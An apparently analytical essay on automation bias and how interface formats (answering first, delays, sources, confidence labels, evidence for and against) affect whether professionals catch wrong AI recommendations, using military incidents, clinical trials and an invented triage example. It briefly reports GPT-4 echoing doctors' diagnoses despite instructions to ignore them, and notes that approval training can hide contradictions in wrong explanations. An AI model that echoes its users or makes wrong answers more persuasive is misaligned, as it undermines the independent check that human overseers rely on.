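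This commission error killed the Tornado's crew, but the operators had little other evidence to look at, and the one independent check, the electronic query, seemed to confirm the classification. If the threat had been real, waiting could have killed the operators. A written rationale might have stated, accurately, that the object was descending fast towards the battery and had not answered the query, which would have made the wrong classification more convincing.

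On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it as climbing. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misinterpret their data. This was nearly the opposite of automation bias, since closer attention to the system's output might have saved the airliner. A general rule to distrust automation would not have prevented the accident.

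Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of someone who rejected a machine's warning. On 26 September 1983, an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

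Petrov could check the warning against what he knew independently of the satellites. By Bayes' rule, a five-missile attack was so improbable beforehand that a false alarm was still more likely, even after a confident warning. The Patriot crew were fighting an enemy that was firing missiles, so a missile seemed likely even before the warning. The triage doctor is better placed than either, because she knows how heart attacks present and can read the nurse's notes on her screen if she has time.

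In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers had approved people selected by an AI system, Lavender, as targets in Gaza after about 20 seconds each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch a woman selected by mistake but hardly any other error. Neither side's account includes the number of wrong targets that the checks caught.

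### Which cases come to light

Investigators start from accidents, so they can learn how deference to a system goes wrong but not how often. Suppose operators accept 10,000 recommendations without checking, of which 200 are wrong and five cause a death. Investigators will examine those five cases and find unchecked acceptance in every one. They will have no reason to examine the 9,800 correct recommendations that operators also accepted without checking, or the 195 wrong ones that did no serious harm.

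The American Defense Science Board's review of the Patriot noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, within range of some 60 Patriot units. This gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a few shootdowns. We can therefore learn little from two shootdowns about how well the crews' habit of trusting the system served them overall, though this doesn't excuse the design or the training.

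Successes are reported selectively too. Petrov became famous because he was right. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician in Nairobi credited AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If the tool had persuaded her to refer a healthy infant, the visit would probably not have made the news.

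Mistakes that involve a written rationale may be especially hard to trace. If the triage doctor accepts level 4 and the man with the aching arm collapses in the waiting room, the patient's record will show that a doctor assigned level 4. An investigator might call it a misdiagnosis and never learn that a paragraph about reflux had been on the screen. Penda's reviewers could trace the LLM's influence only because the clinics had kept its advice and the notes written before and after it.

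## Formats that change when advice appears

Penda's clinicians wrote down their own plan before the LLM's advice arrived. That order might prevent some mistakes, since people can compare the advice with their own answer. But it takes time, and people who have made up their minds may ignore good advice as well as bad. Delaying the advice, or showing it only on request, involves a similar trade-off. Most of the evidence comes from people without a deadline, and only one of the trials below gave professionals a fluent rationale.

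### Making people commit, wait or ask

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice on 199 lay people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave figures for four possible substitutes, without any argument in prose.

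Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. These three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreliance | – | 64% | 48% |
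| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so accuracy must have fallen by about 5 points on the cases where the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the result the same way. The same behaviour would have lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points if the AI had been right 95% of the time. Overreliance on the complete decision, including the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

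The wait takes 30 seconds, half the minute the triage doctor has. Answering before seeing the advice may add less time. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people with timers took 14 seconds longer per case when they did this.

Participants found the forcing versions more complex. When the advice was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit also seemed larger among people who enjoy demanding thought, whose overreliance fell from 77% to 57%, compared with a non-significant fall from 50% to 37% among the rest. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

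### More time with the advice

A format can give people time to form their own view before the advice appears, or extra time afterwards for a chance to move away from the AI's view. Rastogi and colleagues tested the second approach in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), with 47 crowd workers who predicted whether students would pass a course. The workers saw the AI's prediction alongside each student's details, but not the reasons for it. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early.

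The researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, choosing cases in which participants should have known enough to notice. Overreliance on these fell from 52% with 10 seconds to 33% with 25 seconds. Whatever the time limit, participants disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions, three quarters of which were right, so underreliance doesn't seem to have risen. The 15 extra seconds produced a better result than cognitive forcing did, but the evidence is weak. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the estimated benefit per extra second could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

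A second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving extra time where it was expected to help most. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, while others had the same average time spread evenly or at random. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the group that had 25 seconds per case and no AI.

The groups did differ on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People with an even time limit got 36.4% of these right, and people with extra time got 37.5%. Those who had extra time and also saw that the AI's confidence was low got 43.8%. Nobody saw the confidence label without the extra time, so the label may have done most of the work. (People without the AI got 61.8%, so even the best format left much of the harm in place.)

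Participants given extra time but no reason for it also agreed somewhat less with the AI's high-confidence predictions, perhaps because they spent most of their time on its low-confidence ones and came to underestimate it.

### Advice on request, or only on disagreement

An interface can also withhold advice in most cases. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which lay people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time and gave no written reasons. Participants had no deadline.

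In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and on request for the rest. They requested it for 26.5% of those pairs. Compared with automatic advice, advice on request made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (p = 0.049). They seemed more accurate when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant. People mostly asked when they were unsure and then tended to follow the answer whether or not it was correct.

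Showing advice only on request could save a lot of reading. If each answer came with a paragraph that took 30 seconds to read, and operators requested it in just over a quarter of cases, they would spend an average of 8 seconds per case reading. But operators have to recognise when they need help. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, cite a trial in which junior doctors consulted a diagnostic system in only about 2% of cases.

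The second experiment always showed the AI's answer but let 77 people request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 12.6% of pairs, and then followed the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues conclude that scores on request reduced overreliance. However, people who requested a score did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong, and they did significantly worse when it was right. People seem to request an answer when they are undecided and evidence when they doubt the answer they were given.

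In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's only if it differed, which happened for about 15% of pairs. They kept their own answer 84% of the time when the AI's was wrong, but also 41% of the time when it was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to disregard more correct advice.

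That fairly describes how people treated the advice they saw. The result is nearly the opposite when every pair is counted, including pairs where no advice appeared. The percentages below are calculated from the published breakdown.

| | AI's answer always shown | Shown only on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong AI answers that matched the final decision | 28% | 38% |
| Right AI answers that the final decision contradicted | 6.0% | 4.3% |
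| Correct final decisions | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Selective advice appeared only if the AI disagreed with a participant's answer. More of the AI's mistakes went uncorrected with this format because participants often made the same mistake. This happened with 26% of the AI's wrong answers, and participants then saw no advice that might make them reconsider. They also knew when advice would appear, so they could take its absence as confirmation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

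This format would add little time to triage, since a paragraph that takes 30 seconds to read and appears in 15% of cases adds an average of less than 5 seconds per case. It would protect a doctor who recognises the heart attack on her own. If she instead agrees with the software's diagnosis of reflux, no advice would appear, and that might reassure her.

### Professionals who answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI gave a probability for each finding and flagged the likely ones, without reasons. Eleven radiologists saw this advice with the X-ray, and eight saw it after recording a provisional diagnosis.

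On findings where the right answer was clearest, overreliance was 38% when radiologists saw the AI's advice first (AI-first) and 34% when they gave a provisional answer first (human-first), while underreliance was 4% and 6%. Both differences are small and the study had few participants, but they show the same trade-off as the meal experiment. The human-first group revised only 5% of the provisional answers that the AI disagreed with. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group.

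The study found no measurable delay from the extra step. Radiologists took a median of 152 seconds per image with it and 139 without it, but times varied so much between radiologists that the study could have missed a substantial delay.

Human-first advice made more difference for non-critical findings than for critical ones. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, AI-first radiologists recorded it 76% of the time and human-first radiologists 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may already have been thinking for themselves about critical findings, since an animal's life could depend on them.

 

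Doctors working with an LLM showed no such reluctance to revise. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a custom version of GPT-4. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is a co-author. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases and were told to put quality before quantity, so the study tested how fluent advice affects professionals, but not under deadline pressure.

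In the AI-first workflow, doctors pasted in the case and read GPT-4's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the human-first workflow, they answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted in the case with their answers, and then revised or kept those answers. Both workflows offered a table comparing the doctor's diagnoses with GPT-4's, with criticisms of each.

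| | Ordinary sources only | AI-first | Human-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | – | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Both workflows clearly beat ordinary sources, whereas in Goh and colleagues' trial, access to GPT-4 hardly helped doctors on the same cases. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (p = 0.22), and Everett and colleagues' trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). They were also 57 seconds faster per case, but this difference was not significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six human-first doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

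Showing the AI's opinion first therefore probably worked somewhat better. But GPT-4 alone scored 87%, higher than either group of doctors, and its advice contained no planted errors. Both conditions favour whichever format gives the advice more influence. The trial did not measure overreliance or underreliance. In the human-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors saw the advice and fell in 12, so the advice also did some harm.

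The human-first order also influenced GPT-4. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had answered first. It had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore not give the LLM her first answer. Triage software could easily prevent this influence by producing its recommendation from the nurse's notes before the doctor chooses a level, and hiding it until she has chosen.

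### Suggestions before a doctor has a hypothesis

Kostopoulou's research gives the strongest reason to doubt that people should always answer before seeing advice. Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient. Those ideas determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers, so advice that arrives afterwards may come too late.

In the 2014 trial, 297 British general practitioners (GPs) diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for information over the internet. One group first saw a list of about 17 possible diagnoses on average, for at least 20 seconds. A second group saw a list only after giving a diagnosis, and could then ask more questions or change their answer. The early list raised accuracy from 63% to 69% (p = 0.027). The late list raised it to 65%, which could be chance. Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues repeated the trial with 150 Greek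 doctors in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (2015) and again found that early suggestions helped. Doctors who received late suggestions rarely changed their diagnosis.

The benefit also appeared in face-to-face consultations. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) had 34 GPs see actors playing patients in 10-minute appointments. Accuracy was 49.5% without the early list and 58.3% with it. Consultations with the list lasted 41 seconds longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a shorter delay would be much harder for a triage doctor to accommodate than for a GP.

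These trials can't measure overreliance, because the lists never recommended a single diagnosis and, in the online trials, always included the right one. Like the lists, a paragraph arguing for level 4 would reach the doctor before she had formed a hypothesis, but it might supply the wrong one.

Even an early list of suggested diagnoses may have drawbacks. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on why such lists help, which found no clear mechanism. But when their own first idea was on the list, doctors tended to ask for less information, become more certain and change their diagnosis less often.

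A system could combine the two approaches by showing possibilities early and the recommendation late. The triage screen could list a few dangerous causes of chest pain as soon as the patient arrives, and reveal the proposed level only after the doctor has chosen her own. None of these trials tested that combination.

### A 20-second step in a 60-second decision

Suppose the triage doctor has 60 seconds per patient. In a human-first step, she spends 20 of them reading the nurse's notes and choosing a triage level before the software's level and rationale appear. In this invented example, 30 of every 100 patients have either a potentially deadly complaint or a low-confidence recommendation from the software.

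| | Patients | Seconds each without the step | Seconds each with the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High harm or low confidence | 30 | 55 | 75 |
| All others | 70 | 35 | 55 |

If the limit applies to each patient separately, she has time for the step only in cases that would otherwise take 40 seconds or less. Those include sprained ankles but not chest pains, where the step matters more.

If she can save time on one patient and spend it on another, she can fit the step in for some of them. She has 100 minutes for 100 patients. She needs 68 minutes without the step and 102 if she uses it for everyone. Using it only for the 30 high-harm or low-confidence cases brings the total to 78 minutes. Each of those cases still takes 75 seconds. If that is too long, the hospital could cut the rationale from 120 words to 60, which at a normal reading speed would save 15 seconds and bring each case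 down to a minute.

The rule may also do more good than using the step for everyone. Suppose the software is wrong about 6 of the 30 selected patients and 4 of the other 70, and that the step reduces overreliance by 16 points and increases underreliance by 5, as in the meal experiment. Suppose also that accepting a wrong level does 1,000 units of harm in the selected cases and 100 in the others, while rejecting a right level always does 100.

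| | Harm prevented by the step | Harm caused by the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 selected patients | 960 | 120 |
| 70 other patients | 64 | 330 |

For the other 70 patients, the step would do net harm even if it took no time. Lay people choosing ingredients are a poor guide to how doctors would behave, but the smaller changes seen among the veterinary radiologists (4 points less overreliance and 2 points more underreliance) lead to the same conclusion. With those changes, the step would prevent 240 units of harm and cause 48 among the selected patients. Among the others, it would prevent 16 and cause 132.

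The extra step's benefit depends largely on how the software selects cases. A rule that adds the step when the proposed level is 1 or 2 would miss the man with the aching arm, because the software proposes level 4. A low-confidence rule would also miss him if the software gave its mistaken level a high confidence score. The high-harm rule has to use the complaint, chest pain, rather than the software's assessment of it. Rastogi and colleagues' results also suggest telling the doctor why a case has the extra step, because otherwise she may not use the added time to question the recommendation.

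Habit could weaken any of these steps. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes a heart-screening system that works well for months and then suddenly starts to miss murmurs, and mentions cognitive forcing as a proposed way to keep doctors engaged. After months of reliable results, a doctor could choose any level in two seconds just to see the software's recommendation, and the record would still show that she answered first.

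## Formats that change what the operator is shown

A doctor who clicks through a human-first step without thinking still has to read the next screen. Changing that screen could help her if it makes wrong recommendations look different from right ones and she can see the difference within her minute. In terms of the Bayesian test, a good format raises the ratio of how often people accept right recommendations to how often they accept wrong ones. Most experiments on such formats used lay participants and had no deadline.

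### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources with 308 lay participants. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, which was right half the time. The answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three web links, both or neither. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers told it which answer to justify.

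| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Average time per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 | 82 seconds |

The ratios are low because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations led people to accept more right and wrong answers, and the increase was not significantly larger for right ones. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002).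 When people saw both an explanation and sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

Most of the benefit seems to have come when people opened the links, which they did only about a quarter of the time. When they did, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When they had links but didn't open them, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also spent 2.1 minutes on a question instead of 1.1, and the triage doctor has only one minute.

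Her sources could be much quicker to check than a web page. If the software showed the relevant line of the nurse's notes beside each claim, she wouldn't need to open anything. But a source exposes a mistake only if it contains the missing fact. Kim and colleagues used links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which often contained the right answer, whereas a link to the monitor would only confirm that the man's pulse is normal.

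Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful. Training a model for approval may also remove such contradictions, as it did in Wen and colleagues' test.

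### Length and stated confidence

A hospital could also shorten the rationale or have the software indicate its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 lay people to read an LLM's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which date from 2022 to 2024. On a scale from 0.5 (guesswork) to 1, participants scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations did not convey useful information about when to doubt the answer.

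In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers (they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest). Most participants knew little about the subjects. An expert might get more out of a long explanation, but the triage doctor doesn't have time to read one that only makes her more confident.

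The confidence phrases strongly affected what people believed, and "I am sure" raised their confidence in an answer whether or not it was right. Such phrases are therefore useful only if they reflect how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by selecting the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers were no more accurate, probably because they had nothing better to fall back on. When they overruled the LLM, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM had been right on 39% of the same questions. A triage doctor who doubts a level 4 rating, by contrast, can examine the patient.

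An invented example shows how much a good confidence signal might help her. Suppose the software is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and she has time to check 30. If she checks the 30 that the software marks as least certain, and its marks score 0.78 on the same scale, she will look at 15 of the 20 mistakes. If she picks the 30 least convincing explanations and judges them as well as the lay readers did, she will look at about nine. Picking at random would give her six. (The calculation assumes that each method simply sorts patients into two groups, doubtful and not doubtful.)

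A number is the quickest of these signals to read. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 lay people estimated the chance that a person's income was above the median. Those who saw only a simple statistical model's estimate took 41 seconds per case, the same as those who had no help. Low-confidence labels and traffic-light ratings, which seemed to help in earlier experiments, are almost as quick to read. However, none of these signals can reveal a mistake that the system makes with high confidence.

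### Warnings and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with an LLM's advice. The 400 crowd workers answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answers first, then read GPT-4o's advice and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, which recommended an answer and argued for it in a few sentences. A second group saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the least probable words highlighted. A fourth saw an argument that never stated the answer.

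The table gives the results for the law school questions, where half of the advice was wrong. It covers only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Format | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

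People who saw highlighting or a hidden answer accepted less wrong advice, but they seem to have accepted less right advice too. Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). That is weak evidence, because the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and the reminder did not significantly raise the ratio for the jars. The reminder was also the same for right and wrong advice, so it could help only by prompting people to check. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore such reminders, as hospital staff do with alarms.

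The highlighting marked words to which the LLM had assigned a low probability, but a word can be improbable because several others would have done just as well. Participants did not know what the highlighting was based on. Their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they had made the right choice. Hidden answers took the most time. On the jars, people with hidden answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, as those with ordinary advice.

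Hospitals could instead warn staff about the software's weaknesses before they start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 lay people in the UK in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Participants rated an image-recognition model's predictions about 15 skin lesions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Beforehand, some participants saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction a lot.

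Examples alone made little difference to how closely people's trust matched the model's performance. The warning about limitations had small, inconsistent effects on their ratings of individual predictions. The set of 15 lesions each person saw mattered much more, partly because the model performed better on some sets than others. Ventura and colleagues measured trust rather than acceptance, so the warning might have affected decisions in ways they didn't record. But a general warning is unlikely to help the triage doctor much, because she still wouldn't know which of tonight's patients the software has graded wrongly.

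### Explanations that adapt to trust

A warning may help a doctor who trusts the software too much but harm one who already ignores it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore varied the explanation according to how much people trusted the AI. Participants judged 30 cases and rated their trust out of 10 after each one. Lay people answered science questions, while doctors recruited online chose between four diagnoses for a written list of symptoms. In the diagnosis task, a simulated AI was right about 71% of the time and always gave a numerical confidence score.

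When doctors saw no explanations, both high and low trust were associated with errors. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then added explanations written by GPT-4o. When trust was below 5, participants read three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer. When it was above 8, they read one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced underreliance when trust was low by 13–31%, depending on the task. The counter-explanations reduced overreliance when trust was high by 10–23%. The total of the two error rates also fell, so participants weren't just rejecting more answers indiscriminately. Explanations worked less well when they appeared with every case, and constant supporting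 explanations made the doctors less accurate.

This is some of the better evidence that prose can help professionals tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A reason to doubt a recommendation gives a doctor something specific to look for, which a fixed reminder doesn't. But each format had only 20 doctors, and they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. Participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. A ten-second pause without an explanation helped lay people whose trust was high, so waiting may have been part of the benefit.

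Triage software would also need a measure of the doctor's trust in it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour but could not do so accurately. Asking the doctor for a rating after every patient would take time, and her ratings would be less informative than those in the experiment because she seldom learns whether the software was right.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

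Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that software set out the evidence for and against the plausible options and let the operator decide, instead of recommending and defending a single answer. He calls this evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion. The system might list melanoma, a less dangerous cancer and a patch of sun damage as possible diagnoses, with the findings that support and contradict each. Unlike a ranked list of diagnoses, this format has to show the evidence against the most likely one.

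Two trials of the idea reached different results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A statistical model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw no prediction, only charts of the evidence for and against each price band.

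Overreliance, counted as any answer that matched the model's wrong one, was 74% with the prediction and 53% without it. Underreliance was 18% with the prediction and 24% without it. Both groups took about 18 minutes. A third group saw only the evidence behind the model's prediction, without learning which price band it referred to. Their overreliance was 54%, but their underreliance was 41%, so the comparison between options seems to have made the evidence usable.

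The value of the exchange depends on the machine's accuracy. If both kinds of error do equal harm, and everyone who rejects a wrong prediction finds the right answer, removing the prediction is worthwhile only when the machine is right less than about 76% of the time. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm, as in the triage example, this threshold rises to about 97%.

Evidence without a recommendation can still mislead. For one house, the charts showed evidence for a medium price and strong evidence against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the price was actually high.

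In the income experiment, Kornowicz found no benefit from letting people click to see evidence for and against a high income without showing them the model's estimate. GPT-4o worded the evidence. Kornowicz scored people by the average squared error of their estimates, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. They scored 0.230 with evidence on request, 0.200 with no help and 0.173 with the estimate alone. These differences could easily be chance, since each person judged only four cases. The difference in time was clearer, with the three groups that had evidence taking between 52 and 57 seconds per case and those without it taking 41.

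The two results are compatible. The house-price model was wrong half the time, so hiding its predictions removed a lot of bad advice, whereas the income model was right about three quarters of the time. Le and colleagues also did not test showing a prediction without evidence, the format that did best in the income experiment.

Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when people have to make decisions at scale, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* notes that weighing the evidence takes more effort. In triage, the high stakes favour weighing the evidence, but a doctor may have dozens of patients in a shift and a minute for each.

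### Questions and alerts without advice

Software could also ask the operator a question, such as "Does the pain spread to his arm?" In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) recommend software that prompts operators to question its output, look for inconsistencies and consider other interpretations. They think such prompts may be especially valuable when people have little time to deliberate.

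Neerincx and colleagues also recommend giving people limited amounts of information, adapted to what they can attend to at that moment. For recurring decisions, they suggest prepared routines, such as simple rules, memory aids, rehearsed scenarios and "plays", which are agreed patterns of action like a sports team's. These guidelines are expert judgement, based on a literature review and two expert workshops, and Neerincx and colleagues did not test whether they reduce errors.

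A prepared routine seems promising for the triage desk because staff can do some of the thinking when nobody is waiting. A doctor who has practised asking every patient with chest pain about sweating and arm pain doesn't need the AI's explanation to mention them. On-screen questions are harder to get right, because one about arm pain can appear only if the software's designers or its model have identified arm pain as relevant. A general question such as "Have you considered alternatives?" would be much like a fixed reminder to verify, and staff would probably learn to click past it.

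An alert can also direct attention without recommending an action. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games, an AI told players that a position was critical, and in others it showed them the best move. Players chose better moves in the critical positions when they saw the best move than when they only received an alert. But they played worse in the moves that followed, whereas players who had received an alert played better. For expert players, the alert gave over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move.

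The AI's moves were extremely accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether alerts protect people from bad advice. Poulidis and colleagues recommend explicit instructions when speed is critical and the AI is reliable, but they present this as advice to managers, not as an experimental result.

### One sepsis alert in four forms

Suppose a woman had a hip operation yesterday. Her pulse is fast, her blood pressure has dropped and she has a slight fever. The ward's software proposes treatment for sepsis, but she is bleeding internally. The best clue is a sharp fall in her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The table shows four ways to write this invented alert, with reading times at 240 words a minute.

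| Form | Text | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent paragraph | This patient is likely to be developing sepsis and should receive antibiotics and intravenous fluids without delay. Her heart rate has risen to 118 and her blood pressure has fallen to 92/54, a combination that suggests her circulation is failing in response to infection. Her temperature of 38.1 °C supports this interpretation, and her recent hip operation provides a plausible source. Because outcomes worsen with each hour of delay, treatment should begin now, before culture results are available. | 19 seconds |
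| Recommendation with confidence | Sepsis: 82% likely. Start antibiotics and fluids. | 2 seconds |
| Checkable findings | Possible sepsis. Consider antibiotics and fluids. For: blood pressure 92/54 (monitor, 06:40); temperature 38.1 °C (nurse's chart, 06:30). Against: haemoglobin 81 g/L, was 124 yesterday (laboratory, 06:10). | 7 seconds |
| Description only | Blood pressure 92/54, was 128/76 at 02:00. Heart rate 118, was 84. Temperature 38.1 °C. Haemoglobin 81 g/L, was 124 yesterday. | 5 seconds |

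The paragraph would read almost the same if the woman did have sepsis. The measurements it cites are all correct, so a doctor who checks them will find nothing wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations of this kind made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. The best evidence on deadlines is still Haduong and Smith's experiment, which tested crowd workers, not professionals.

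With the two-second version, the doctor has only the 82% to go on. If the software usually gives lower figures when it is wrong, she can save her time for the doubtful alerts, but she would still not catch the error in this one. Researchers have tested bare recommendations with deadlines more than any other form, for example in luggage screening and in predicting students' results. Those participants were lay people, and most saw no statement of confidence.

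The third version lets the operator see the mistake on the screen. A doctor who sees that haemoglobin has fallen by a third will probably think of bleeding, and she can confirm the result in the laboratory record. The evidence for each part is indirect. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers among lay people, and counter-explanations reduced overreliance among doctors who trusted the AI. None of these experiments tested the two together, with or without a deadline. In the closest timed experiment, the one with the sick aliens, participants could check a short reason against a single rule but saw no contrary findings.

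This form also depends on the software finding the right contrary fact. If its model had given the haemoglobin enough weight, it might not have proposed sepsis. A separate program could avoid this problem by listing the most abnormal recent result that the proposed diagnosis doesn't explain, without deciding which diagnosis is right. But every alert, even a correct one, would then include an objection. Doctors might reject more correct alerts or stop reading the objections. Similarly, constant counter-explanations helped Srinivasan and Thomason's participants less than occasional ones.

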